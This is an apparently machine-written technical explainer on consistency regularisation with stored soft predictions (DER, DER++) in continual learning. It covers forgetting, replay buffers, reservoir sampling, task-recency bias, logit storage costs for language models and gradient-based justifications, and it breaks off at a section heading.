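# Consistency regularisation on stored soft predictions: effects on forgetting, calibration and robustness

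## Forgetting, replay buffers and soft predictions

Continual learning means training a single model on data that arrives in stages. A neural network that learns one task and then a second, without going back to the first, usually loses most of its skill at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The most common remedy is replay, in which the training program keeps a few old examples in a small memory, the buffer, and mixes them into the new training data. Consistency regularisation on stored soft predictions extends replay by also storing the network's earlier outputs for each old example. It adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as the network's current outputs move away from the stored ones.

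The practical interest is largely in reducing cost. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that companies with new data for an existing network tend to retrain it from scratch on all the data. Training on the new data alone does not work, and even continued training on old and new data together often gives disappointing results.

### Why new training overwrites the old

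A network that classifies pictures ends in a layer with one output per class. Its raw output scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. For class *k* with logit *z*ₖ,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so a class gains probability when its own logit rises or when the others fall. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log *p* for the correct class. Each training step moves the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, a little in the direction that lowers this loss on the pictures at hand.

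Suppose a network with four outputs first learns to classify cats and dogs, then trains only on pictures of cows and horses. In this second stage, lowering the cat and dog logits always reduces the loss, and there are no cat or dog pictures to push them back up. Weights deeper in the network that used to separate cats from dogs shift towards separating cows from horses. By the end, the network classifies a picture of a cat as a cow or a horse.

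McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 trained simple networks on one set of data after another and found drastic forgetting after only a little new training. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. The same network learns both tasks when training alternates between them, so lack of room in the network is not the cause of the forgetting.

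*Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes another problem besides weight drift, called inter-task confusion. The network never trains on cats and cows together, so it has no chance to learn what distinguishes them. This would be true even if its old weights had not changed.

### What the network must decide at test time

How much inter-task confusion matters depends on how the network is tested. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts continual learning problems by whether the network receives the task's identity along with the test picture and, if not, whether it has to infer it.

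- **Task-incremental learning.** The task's identity comes with the picture. A cat arrives with the information that it belongs to the first task, and the network only has to choose between cat and dog.
- **Class-incremental learning.** No such hint comes, and the network must choose among all the classes so far: cat, dog, cow or horse.
- **Domain-incremental learning.** The classes stay the same and the inputs change, as when a network learns to recognise the same objects first indoors and then outdoors. It must name the object and has no need to name the setting.

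The same data can give very different results in the task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental versions of a problem. On Split MNIST, which divides a dataset of handwritten digits into five pairs, van de Ven and colleagues found that plain sequential training ended at 84.3%, 60.1% and 19.9% accuracy respectively. Training on all the digits at once gave more than 98% in every version. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached 99.1% in the task-incremental version, where the task's identity was available, but only 20.6% in the class-incremental version, barely above plain sequential training. Replay with 100 stored pictures per class reached 88.8% in the class-incremental version. The likely reason for the gap is inter-task confusion. Holding the old weights steady does not teach a network to tell a 1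 from a 2 if the two digits came in different tasks, whereas replay trains it on both together.

### Benchmarks and scores

Most of the experiments on the consistency penalty come from two papers. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduced Dark Experience Replay, a form of replay that stores logits. *Consistency is the Key to Further Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Bhat, Zonooz and Arani, 2022) compared many versions of the penalty under one set-up. The table lists Bhat and colleagues' benchmarks, with their final average accuracies (in per cent) for two reference points. Buzzega and colleagues use all of these benchmarks except Sequential CIFAR-100.

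| Benchmark | What arrives | Setting | Plain sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 5 tasks of 2 classes | Class-incremental | 19.6 | 92.2 |
| Sequential CIFAR-100 | Small colour photographs, 5 tasks of 20 classes | Class-incremental | 17.5 | 70.6 |
| Sequential Tiny-ImageNet | Photographs, 10 tasks of 20 classes | Class-incremental | 7.9 | 60.0 |
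| Rotated MNIST | All ten digits in each of 20 tasks, with a new random rotation per task | Domain-incremental | 70.8 | 96.5 |
| MNIST-360 | Two digits at a time, slowly rotating | Mixed, with no marked task boundaries | 21.1 | 82.1 |

Buzzega and colleagues designed MNIST-360 to resemble a stream of data that isn't divided into separate tasks. It goes through nine pairs of digits (0 and 1, then 1 and 2, and so on to 8 and 0) three times while the digits rotate, and the training program gets no signal when the pair changes. The dataset leaves out the digit 9 because a rotated 6 looks the same.

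Final average accuracy is a simple mean. After the last task, the experimenter tests the network on unseen examples from every task and averages the results. With *T* tasks, and *a* with subscripts *T*, *j* for the accuracy on task *j* after training on task *T*,

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

The lower baseline is sequential training with no defence against forgetting, and the upper baseline is joint training on all the data at once. Sequential training scores 19.6% on Sequential CIFAR-10, about what a network would score if it got 98% of the last task right and everything else wrong.

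Average accuracy doesn't show whether a network forgot old tasks or failed to learn new ones. A network that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average as one that learned the first task perfectly and then learned nothing more. Many papers therefore also report forgetting, which for each earlier task is the network's best accuracy on it at any point minus its accuracy at the end of training.

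The ceiling also depends on training length. Buzzega and colleagues train on each CIFAR-10 task for 50 passes. With a single pass, even joint training reached only 56.7% instead of 92.2%, so a low score would reflect too little training as well as forgetting.

### The buffer and reservoir sampling

Buzzega and colleagues test buffers of 200, 500 and 5,120 examples, so most of what the network sees has to go. The usual way to choose what stays is reservoir sampling, an old procedure for drawing a fair sample from a stream of unknown length. Vitter (1985), in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir*, credits the basic version to Alan Waterman. For a buffer with *M* slots it runs as follows:

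1. Put the first *M* examples straight into the buffer.
2. When the *n*th example arrives, with *n* greater than *M*, draw a whole number at random from 1 to *n*.
3. If the number is *M* or less, the new example overwrites the slot with that number. Otherwise, discard the new example.

After *n* examples, each one has the same chance, *M*/*n*, of being in a buffer of *M* slots. This holds for the newest example because *M* of the *n* possible draws let it in. Suppose an older example had chance *M*/(*n*−1) before the newest arrived. It is replaced only if the draw picks its slot, which has probability 1/*n*, so it survives with probability (*n*−1)/*n*. Multiplying the two gives *M*/*n*, and the argument repeats for each new arrival. A buffer of 500 slots therefore holds any given example with probability 5% after 10,000 examples and 1% after 50,000.

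Reservoir sampling doesn't need to know the length of the stream or where one task ends and the next begins, so it suits a benchmark like MNIST-360. When the buffer is tiny, though, it can leave out whole classes. With ten equally common classes and ten slots, a particular class has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of having no example in the buffer. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) found in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* that reservoir sampling worked best in general, but that below about three examples per class it often lost all examples of some early classes. Methods that reserve slots for every class did better with buffers that small.

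*Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) still uses reservoir sampling over chunks of text to fill its language model's long-term store.

### Experience replay

Plain experience replay (ER) trains on the buffer in the most direct way. At each step the program takes a small batch of new examples, draws another batch at random from the buffer, makes one update to the weights using both, and then offers the new examples to the buffer. The loss is

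$$\mathcal{L}_{ER} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{M}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here *D*ₜ is the current task's data, 𝓜 the buffer, *f*(*x*) the network's prediction for input *x*, *y* the true label, ℓ the cross-entropy loss and α the weight on the old examples. If the buffer could hold every past example, ER would amount to joint training.

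Chaudhry and colleagues found that a network trained repeatedly on the same few pictures can still generalise. Even one stored example per class raised average accuracy by between 7% and 17%, although their networks were given the task's identity at test time, which makes the problem easier.

ER leaves much more forgetting in the class-incremental setting. Bhat and colleagues report its accuracy on each task of Sequential CIFAR-10 with a buffer of 500. After the fifth task, the network scored 40.2% on the first task, 35.4% on the second, 56.6% on the third, 83.0% on the fourth and 98.0% on the fifth. The average of 62.6% is three times the floor, but accuracy on the first task had been 98.6% just after the network learned it, and forgetting averaged 41.5 percentage points over the first four tasks.

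### Task recency bias

Those five accuracies mostly climb towards the end of the sequence, partly because of task recency bias, the tendency to assign too much probability to the classes learned last. With replay, this bias comes from the size of the buffer. During the fifth task of Sequential CIFAR-10, each of the two new classes has about 5,000 pictures, while the eight old classes share at most 500 buffer slots, or about 60 pictures each. If every update uses 32 new pictures and 32 from the buffer, each new class appears at least 16 times per update and each old class about 4 times.

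This imbalance directly affects the last layer. Each training picture raises the logit of its own class and lowers the logits of all the others, so a class that seldom appears has its logit lowered often and raised rarely. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) describes how the weights of old classes therefore keep shrinking while those of new classes grow. Experiments in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) also implicate the last layer, since freezing the output weights of classes absent from the current task removed much of the bias.

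Bhat and colleagues measured the bias by averaging the probability that the network gave to each task's classes. With ER and a buffer of 500 on Sequential CIFAR-10, the last task received almost four times as much probability as the first. On Sequential Tiny-ImageNet, where a buffer of 500 holds two or three images per class, the last of the ten tasks received 95% of the probability and the first received 0.3%, compared with 10% each under an even split.

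Raising α so that the old examples count for more did not help when Bhat and colleagues tried it on Sequential CIFAR-10. Going from α = 1 to α = 10 cut accuracy from 62.7% to 47.6%, and the last task's share of the probability rose slightly from 0.46 to 0.49. The heavier weight may not have helped because it cannot add variety to the few old images in the buffer.

### Hard and soft targets

However, the buffer can store more information about a picture than its label. In ER, each picture has a hard target, which puts all the probability on the correct class. A soft target is a full vector of the network's past outputs for the picture, either logits or softmax probabilities.

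A handwritten 2 whose lower stroke curls round can look a little like a 3. If a network has only three classes, 2, 3 and 7, and its logits for this picture are 5, 3 and 0, softmax gives a soft target of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The hard target is 1, 0 and 0, as for every other 2 in the dataset. The soft target also records that this 2 resembles a 3 far more than a 7. Another 2, with a straight back and a faint base, might look more like a 7 than a 3.

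Buzzega and colleagues argue that such similarities between classes are worth keeping because they remain true when the task changes. For example, if 2s look like 3s in the first task of Rotated MNIST, they still do after a rotation. Storing them also takes little extra memory, since a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) and its logits add ten more.

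## How the consistency penalty works

The consistency penalty uses those ten extra numbers as a target each time the buffered picture comes up again.

### The loss

Bhat and colleagues write the full objective as the ER loss plus one more term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{M}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim \mathcal{M}}\big[d(h(x),z)\big]$$

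The cross-entropy loss on the new data and the buffered labels is unchanged. In the added term, *h*(*x*) is the network's current logits for a buffered image, *z* is the logits stored with that image, and *d* is a distance between the two. The coefficient β sets the weight of that distance. DER uses squared error summed over all classes, one of ten distances that Bhat and colleagues try.

Buzzega and colleagues arrived at DER by simplifying a loss they couldn't compute. Ideally, a network learning its fifth task would also keep matching the outputs it gave at the end of each earlier task, on all of that task's data. Most of that data is gone, so they match outputs on the buffer alone. They also wanted a method that works without marked task boundaries. They therefore store whatever logits the network produces when a picture enters the buffer, which may be long before the end of the task.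 Finally, they compare logits instead of probabilities, because softmax discards some information. The DER loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{DER} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim \mathcal{M}}\big[\lVert h(x)-z\rVert_2^2\big]$$

DER makes no use of buffered labels, and this can hurt when the data changes suddenly. Suppose the first cows arrive just after a long run of cats and dogs. The network gives them high dog logits, a few of them enter the buffer with those logits, and DER goes on training the network to classify those particular cows as dogs. DER++ adds the labels back as a correction:

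$$\mathcal{L}_{DER++} = \mathcal{L}_{DER} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{M}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

DER++ uses α to weight the logits and β to weight the labels, whereas Bhat and colleagues' formula uses α for the labels and β for the logits. Anyone copying settings from one paper to the other has to swap the two values.

The distance can also differ in scale. Bhat and colleagues use the mean squared error, which divides the sum of squared differences by the number of classes. A weight of 0.5 on the sum is therefore equivalent to a weight of 5 on the mean with ten classes, and to 100 with the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Buzzega and colleagues report that DER++ isn't very sensitive to either of its weights, and that setting both to 0.5 gives stable results.

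### One training step

One step of DER++ on Sequential CIFAR-10 runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 32 new pictures with their labels.
2. Draw two separate batches from the buffer, one for the logit term and one for the label term.
3. Augment all the pictures, which means cropping each one at random and flipping some of them left to right.
4. Run the pictures through the network to get their logits.
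5. Compute the three terms of the loss and add them up with their weights.
6. Work out the gradient of the total and move the network's weights a small step against it. (Buzzega and colleagues' printed algorithm has a plus sign here where it needs a minus.)
7. Offer the new pictures to the buffer by reservoir sampling, each with its label and the logits from step 4.

Bhat and colleagues' algorithm also draws from the buffer twice, so a buffered image usually contributes to only one of the two buffer terms in a step. With 32 images per batch, DER++ processes 96 images per step and ER processes 64. DER leaves out the label batch, and Buzzega and colleagues found its running time comparable to ER's.

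Recording the targets takes no extra computation, since the network has to produce logits for the new pictures anyway. The buffer keeps the original picture, but the stored logits are computed from a cropped or flipped version, so the program needs both. In the code library from AImageLab, Buzzega and colleagues' research group, the training step for ER already receives each new picture with and without augmentation.

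### A worked example

The network in this example learns cats and dogs first, then cows and horses. During the first task, the buffer stores a picture of a cat with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 each for cow and horse, which give probabilities of 87%, 12%, 0.6% and 0.6%. Partway through the second task, the network's logits for the same picture are 2, 1, 3 and 1, so it classifies the picture as a cow with 61% confidence.

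The squared error between the old and new logits is

$$(2-4)^2 + (1-2)^2 + (3+1)^2 + (1+1)^2 = 25$$

The gradient for each logit is twice the gap between its present and stored values. Training steps against the gradient, so every logit moves back towards its stored value, and those with the widest gaps move fastest. The table shows the push on each logit when both loss weights are 0.5. For simplicity, the picture contributes to both buffer terms, and the logits move directly, by a tenth of the total push. In a real network, the step changes the network's weights, which shifts the logits of many pictures at once.

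| | Cat | Dog | Cow | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored logits | 4 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Present logits | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Push from the label | +0.39 | −0.04 | −0.31 | −0.04 |
| Push from the penalty | +2 | +1 | −4 | −2 |
| Total push | +2.39 | +0.96 | −4.31 | −2.04 |
| Logits after the step | 2.24 | 1.10 | 2.57 | 0.80 |

The probability of cat rises from 22% to 34%, and that of cow falls from 61% to 47%. One more step like this would put cat ahead.

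Cross-entropy on the label lowers every logit except the correct one, so it lowers the dog logit. The penalty raises the dog logit, because the network used to give this picture a fairly high one. This preserves the information that this cat resembles a dog. The penalty also pushes much harder in this example, because its push grows with the gap between the current and stored logits, while the label's push on any logit can never exceed its weight, here 0.5, however wrong the prediction is.

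The network produced the targets of −1 for cow and horse before it had seen either animal, so they contain no real information about how much this cat looks like a horse. In *Class-Incremental Continual Learning into the eXtended DER-verse*, Boschini and colleagues (2022) try to fix this kind of weakness.

Once all four logits are back at their stored values, the penalty's gradient is zero, but the loss on the label still raises the cat logit and lowers the others. In this example, the two gradients cancel when the cat logit is about 4.06 and the dog logit is about 1.95, so the two terms conflict only mildly.

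Pomponi, Devoto and Scardapane (2024) think it is more serious in practice. In *Class incremental learning with probability dampening and cascaded gated classifier*, they trained an image network with ordinary replay on CIFAR-10 in five tasks, using a buffer of 500. The logits for the correct classes of the buffered pictures kept growing throughout training. The network forgot almost nothing about the buffered pictures from the third and fourth tasks, while its accuracy on unseen pictures from those tasks fell quickly. They conclude that training on buffered labels leads to memorising, that matching old outputs counteracts this, and that combining the two takes careful tuning. Their method drops the buffered labels and only matches old outputs.

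However, DER++ scored higher than DER on most of Buzzega and colleagues' benchmarks, so the labels seem to help on balance there. The results may disagree because the targets differ. Pomponi and colleagues take theirs from the network at the start of the current task, after it had learned all the earlier ones. DER's targets include logits from early in a task, which labels are most needed to correct.

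### Consistency across small image changes

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, Buzzega and colleagues crop and flip a buffered image anew each time they replay it, but keep its stored logits fixed. The penalty therefore compares the network's output on one crop with its past output on another. Because all crops of an image share one target, pulling their outputs towards it also pulls those outputs towards each other. Buzzega and colleagues call this an implicit consistency loss.

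With squared error, it is possible to separate the two effects exactly. Let *a* be a random augmentation and let *h̄*(*x*) be the network's average logits over all augmentations of the picture. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_a\lVert h(a(x))-z\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar h(x)-z\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_a\lVert h(a(x))-\bar h(x)\rVert^2$$

On the right, ‖*h̄*(*x*) − *z*‖² measures how far the network's average output has drifted since the picture entered the buffer. The other term measures how much the output varies across augmented versions of the picture. Suppose the stored cat logit is 4, and the network now gives 3 for the picture and 5 for its mirror image. The average is still 4, but each output is off by 1, so the penalty still pushes the two together.

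Semi-supervised learning, in which much of the training data has no labels, uses the same kind of penalty under the same name. Bhat and colleagues describe it as altering an input in a way that preserves its meaning and penalising the network if its output changes. In continual learning, the penalty discourages output changes caused by further training as well as those caused by altering the image. Buzzega and colleagues describe augmentation only for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, so on Rotated MNIST the penalty presumably acts only against changes caused by further training.

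### Where the targets come from

Matching old outputs predates DER and comes from knowledge distillation, in which a student network trains to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. In continual learning, the teacher is usually an earlier version of the same network. Methods differ mainly in which images they compare outputs on and when they fix the targets.

| Method | Pictures for the comparison | Source of the targets | Needs task boundaries |
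|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | New task's pictures, no buffer | Network at the start of the current task | Yes |
| iCaRL | Buffered pictures | One copy of the network, saved at the end of each task | Yes |
| Function Distance Regularization | Buffered pictures | Outputs stored at the end of each task | Yes |
| DER and DER++ | Buffered pictures | Outputs stored as each picture enters the buffer | No |

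Learning without Forgetting (Li and Hoiem, 2016) needs no old pictures. Before training on cows and horses, the program records the old network's outputs on the cow and horse pictures, and during training it penalises changes in those outputs. The penalty protects the network's knowledge of cats and dogs only to the extent that this knowledge affects the outputs for cows and horses. In Buzzega and colleagues' class-incremental tests on CIFAR-10, the method did no better than plain sequential training.

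iCaRL, which Rebuffi and colleagues introduced in the same year, does use a buffer, and takes its targets from a saved copy of the network. It replaces that copy at the end of every task. During the fifth task, the targets for a cat from the first task therefore come from the network as it was after the fourth, including whatever it had already forgotten about cats. Stored outputs don't degrade in this way. The saved copy has an advantage too, since it has trained on the classes of the second, third and fourth tasks and can give meaningful logits for them.

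Function Distance Regularization (FDR), from Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, is the method most similar to DER. Both store outputs for buffered examples, but FDR records them at the end of a task, while DER can record them at any moment in training. Buzzega and colleagues found that DER's targets worked better, even though FDR's come from a network that has finished learning the task, and DER scored far higher in their class-incremental tests on CIFAR-10. They compare DER's mixture of logits from different moments to having several teachers. DER also doesn't need a signal marking the end of each task, so it can run on a stream like MNIST-360.

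Saving a copy of the old network is still common. *Pushing the Limits of Distillation-Based Continual Learning via Classifier-Proximal Lightweight Plugins* (2025) uses logit matching between the old and new networks as its standard example of distillation for image classifiers, and notes that most such methods add a replay buffer.

### What storing the targets costs

The ten logits for a CIFAR-10 picture take 40 bytes at four bytes each, which adds 1.3% to the picture's own 3,072 bytes. For a buffer of 500 pictures, the logits take 20 kilobytes. Saving a copy of the network instead, as iCaRL does, would take about 45 megabytes for the ResNet-18 that Buzzega and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, since it has roughly 11 million weights. The buffer would have to hold over a million pictures before the logits took as much space as the network.

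This comparison reverses for language models. They predict a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each prediction is a separate classification problem with one logit per item in the vocabulary. Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion weights, has a vocabulary of 151,936 items, the figure *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) gives for the Qwen3 family. At two bytes per logit, that is 303,872 bytes per token, as Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) calculate in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*.

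The token itself takes only four bytes. A buffer of 500 documents with 1,000 tokens each would need 2 megabytes for the text and about 152 gigabytes for the logits, while the whole model takes about 16 gigabytes. Keeping the old model therefore takes less space than storing its logits once the buffer holds more than about 53,000 tokens, or 53 such documents. The totals are far larger for the data used to train language models from scratch. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) estimates that storing all the probabilities for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes for Llama 3, which is only one byte per probability.

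Language-model methods therefore tend to keep the old model and recompute its outputs as needed. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), the old model generates the replay text and then supplies a probability for every vocabulary item at each position. The new model trains to match these probabilities, so neither old text nor old logits need to be stored. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that samples from the model could be used in place of its real pretraining data.

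Recomputing also makes it easy to choose between hard and soft targets token by token. *Decoupling Knowledge and Privacy* (2026) replays old examples that may contain private information. At the sensitive positions, the new model learns to match the probabilities the old model gives its most likely tokens, and everywhere else it trains on the true text. This avoids training directly on the private tokens a second time.

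*Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (2026) tested whether soft targets help when everything else is equal. A saved copy of the model generated replay text after the first of two tasks. One run trained on this text with ordinary hard targets, and the other trained to match the saved model's probabilities on it. Forgetting of the first task was 0.085 with hard targets and −0.006 with soft ones, a difference of 0.091 ± 0.017. This experiment isolates the effect of the targets better than comparing two complete methods would, but it covers only two tasks.

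Recomputing the predictions requires keeping the old model in memory during training and running it on every replayed text. The program also needs to know when to save a new copy of the model, so unlike DER, this method depends on task boundaries.

Some methods store a smaller version of the targets instead, commonly by keeping only the *k* most likely tokens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. For Qwen3-8B, the top 256 tokens take 1,536 bytes per position, about 200 times less than the full set.

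Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this leaves part of the model's behaviour unconstrained. The rescaled probabilities depend only on the differences between the kept logits, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the loss, although it does change how much probability the other tokens get. The gradient in that direction is zero, so the loss never corrects an error there.

Khanbayov and Kurban trained Llama-3.2-1B to imitate the larger Llama-3.1-8B with *k* = 256 and no cross-entropy term. Over 500 steps, the average gap between the two models in the probability outside the top 256 grew from 0.028 to 0.057. With the full vocabulary it shrank slightly, to 0.026. Adding cross-entropy on the true text reduced the difference between top-*k* and full-vocabulary training about fourfold but didn't remove it. A DER++-style penalty on top-*k* targets would include such a term, so it should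 be less affected than one without labels. Khanbayov and Kurban also found that the practical effect was smaller than that of choosing a different pair of models.

A replay method can also store much less without losing any information. A language model computes its logits by multiplying a shorter vector, the final hidden state, by a large output matrix. For Qwen3-8B, this vector has 4,096 numbers and takes 8,192 bytes per token, 37 times less than the 151,936 logits. *GeRe* (2025), a replay method for language models, saves the final hidden states of its replay texts and recomputes the logits during training with the original model's output layer. In the example of 500 documents, the hidden states would take about 4 gigabytes and the output matrix another 1.2, compared with 16 for the whole model. Beyond roughly 1.8 million tokens, the whole model takes less space than the hidden states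 and output matrix together.

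## Why matching old outputs should preserve old tasks

There are two arguments for expecting stored outputs to protect old tasks better than stored labels do. The first is that a soft target gives the network more information about each picture than a label does, which matters when the buffer holds only a few hundred pictures. The second is that matching old outputs pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the discarded data would.

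### The information in a soft target

Boschini and colleagues take their version of the information argument from a statistical account of distillation by Menon and colleagues. Some pictures are ambiguous. A blurred photograph might show a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, and its label is then like a single draw from those odds. The argument has three premises:

1. Training on the true probabilities gives the same loss on average as training on labels, with less random variation.
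2. A loss with less random variation helps the network generalise to new pictures.
3. The old network's output is close to the true probabilities.

The loss varies less with a soft target than with a single label. If the network gives the photograph 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, the cross-entropy loss is 0.51 with the label "cat" and 0.92 with the label "dog". With a soft target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, the loss is always 0.63, the average of those two losses weighted by 0.7 and 0.3. The benefit should be largest for small buffers, which have few labels over which the noise can average out.

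The premise about the old network is the weakest, because the network's output is only an estimate of the true class probabilities, and a poor estimate helps less. Most benchmark photographs are fairly clear, so their true probabilities are close to the label and there is little noise to remove. If soft targets still help on these photographs, a likelier reason is that the old network trained on thousands of pictures that are now gone, and its outputs retain some of what it learned about which classes look alike.

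### Training a new network on the buffer alone

Buzzega and colleagues tested how much a network can learn from a replay buffer alone. They ran DER, FDR and plain experience replay on Sequential CIFAR-10 with buffers of 200, 500 and 5,120 images, then trained a new network from scratch on each final buffer. This network learns everything at once and has nothing to forget, so its accuracy on unseen images depends on what the buffer contains. Networks trained on DER's buffers were the most accurate, and their advantage was clearest at the smaller buffer sizes. They also performed best after brief further training on ten more images per class from an old task.

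Boschini and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-100 and on miniImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. The new network again learned more from logits than from labels, and slightly more from both together. Networks learn very little from labels alone at this scale. GDumb, a method that trains only on a buffer of labelled pictures, reached 10.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 500 pictures and 20.7% with 2,000, compared with 70.4% for joint training on all the data.

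These results support the information argument, but they don't show what kind of information matters. Soft targets might help just by keeping the network from becoming overconfident about a few pictures it sees repeatedly. Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, using DER++ on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with a buffer of 500. They kept each picture's score for the correct class and shuffled the other scores among the classes of the same task. For a stored picture of a tiger, for example, the fox's score might be attached to the wolf. The set of scores and the probability of the correct class stayed the same.

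Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points, from 37.6%, and it fell in all 20 repetitions. Some of this loss could come from teaching the network false similarities, so Deng and colleagues also replaced the scores with their average within each task, which removes the similarities without adding false ones. This lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, in a slightly different implementation. The similarities between classes in the old network's scores do seem to matter, although they account for only a small part of DER++'s accuracy.

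### Rebuilding the gradient of the lost data

The gradient argument comes from Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*. It is exact for logistic regression, a model with two classes and no hidden layers. The input *x* is a list of numbers, the logit is the weighted sum *w*ᵀ*x*, and the sigmoid function turns this into *p*_w(*x*), the probability that the label *y* is 1. Training on the old data *D* minimises

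$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(p_w(x),y\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and δ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D} x\,\big[p_w(x)-y\big] + \delta w$$

Let *w*\* be the weights at the end of the old training. If that training reached the minimum, the gradient there is zero:

$$0 = \sum_{(x,y)\in D} x\,\big[p_{w_*}(x)-y\big] + \delta w_*$$

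Subtracting this from the gradient at any other weights *w* changes nothing, since it equals zero, but it cancels every label:

$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_{x\in D} x\,\big[p_w(x)-p_{w_*}(x)\big] + \delta(w-w_*)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the old inputs, the old predictions and the old weights. It is the gradient of a penalty, which is the cross-entropy between old and new predictions plus a term that keeps the weights near *w*\*. Minimising the loss on new data plus this penalty gives exactly the same weights as retraining on all the data.

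A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose four old examples all have *x* = 1, three with label 1 and one with label 0. With δ = 0, the best prediction for each is 0.75. Training on new data moves the prediction to 0.5. The gradient computed from the labels is 3 × (0.5 − 1) + (0.5 − 0) = −1. The gradient computed from the old predictions is also 4 × (0.5 − 0.75) = −1.

Now suppose the buffer has room for only one of the four examples, and we count that example four times to make up for the others. The old prediction still gives −1. The label gives −2 if the buffer kept an example labelled 1, and +2 if it kept the example with the other label, which would push the weight the wrong way. The labels are right on average, but a single label is very noisy, as we would expect from the information argument.

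The derivation relies on four conditions:

- the logit is a linear function of the weights;
- the old training reached its minimum;
- all the old inputs are still available;
- the penalty compares probabilities.

DER doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. It also leaves out the term that keeps the weights near *w*\*, though that term is small when δ is small.

### Which examples to keep

Keeping only some of the inputs does limited damage in logistic regression. If the buffer 𝓜 holds part of the old data, the error in the gradient is the same sum over the discarded examples:

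$$e(w) = \sum_{x\in D\setminus\mathcal{M}} x\,\big[p_w(x)-p_{w_*}(x)\big]$$

A discarded example causes an error only if the model's prediction for it has changed. Nobody knows in advance which predictions will change. However, the change in probability is roughly the change in the logit times *p*(1 − *p*) when the logit changes only slightly, where *p* is the old prediction. This factor is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 and about 0.01 for 0.99. Khan and Swaroop therefore keep the examples with the largest factors, which are the ones the old model was least sure about. They report that choosing examples at random often gave much worse results.

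In tests, the method usually matched full retraining with 2–5% of the old data. One test trained logistic regression to separate odd from even handwritten digits, then removed all the 8s from the data. The method stayed close to 90% accuracy with 5% of the past data, while replay with true labels needed 10% to do the same.

Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020) had already used a similar rule for deep networks in a Bayesian method, in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*. Bayesian learning represents what a model knows after the old tasks as a probability distribution, which becomes the starting point, or prior, for the next task. Computing this distribution exactly would avoid forgetting, but it needs far too much computation for a neural network. Methods such as elastic weight consolidation approximate the distribution over the weights. This can work badly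 because very different weights can produce the same outputs, and a small change to some weights can alter the outputs a lot.

Pan and colleagues put the prior on the network's outputs instead, which is called functional regularisation. They convert the trained network into a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that has an average output for each input and a covariance for each pair of inputs. The part of their penalty that compares predictions is

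$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(m_t-m_{t-1})^\top K_{t-1}^{-1}\,(m_t-m_{t-1})$$

Here *m*ₜ₋₁ contains the old network's outputs on the stored examples, *m*ₜ the current network's outputs, and *K*ₜ₋₁ the covariances under the old network. If *K*ₜ₋₁ were the identity matrix, this would be half the squared error that DER uses. In general, an output with a variance of 4 counts a quarter as much as one with a variance of 1, so outputs can change more where the old network was uncertain. The covariances also prevent two nearly identical images from counting twice.

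Pan and colleagues choose examples by computing the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. With two classes this is *p*(1 − *p*) again, and computing it takes only one pass of the image through the network. On handwritten digits, this selects examples that are hard to classify and lie close to the boundary between classes.

DER's reservoir keeps a random sample instead, so by this reasoning many of its slots go to pictures the network would have classified confidently anyway. But a random sample represents the old data fairly, as long as the penalty's weight makes up for the missing examples. Pan and colleagues' method also needs task boundaries, because it selects examples after each task.

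### Deep networks and unfinished training

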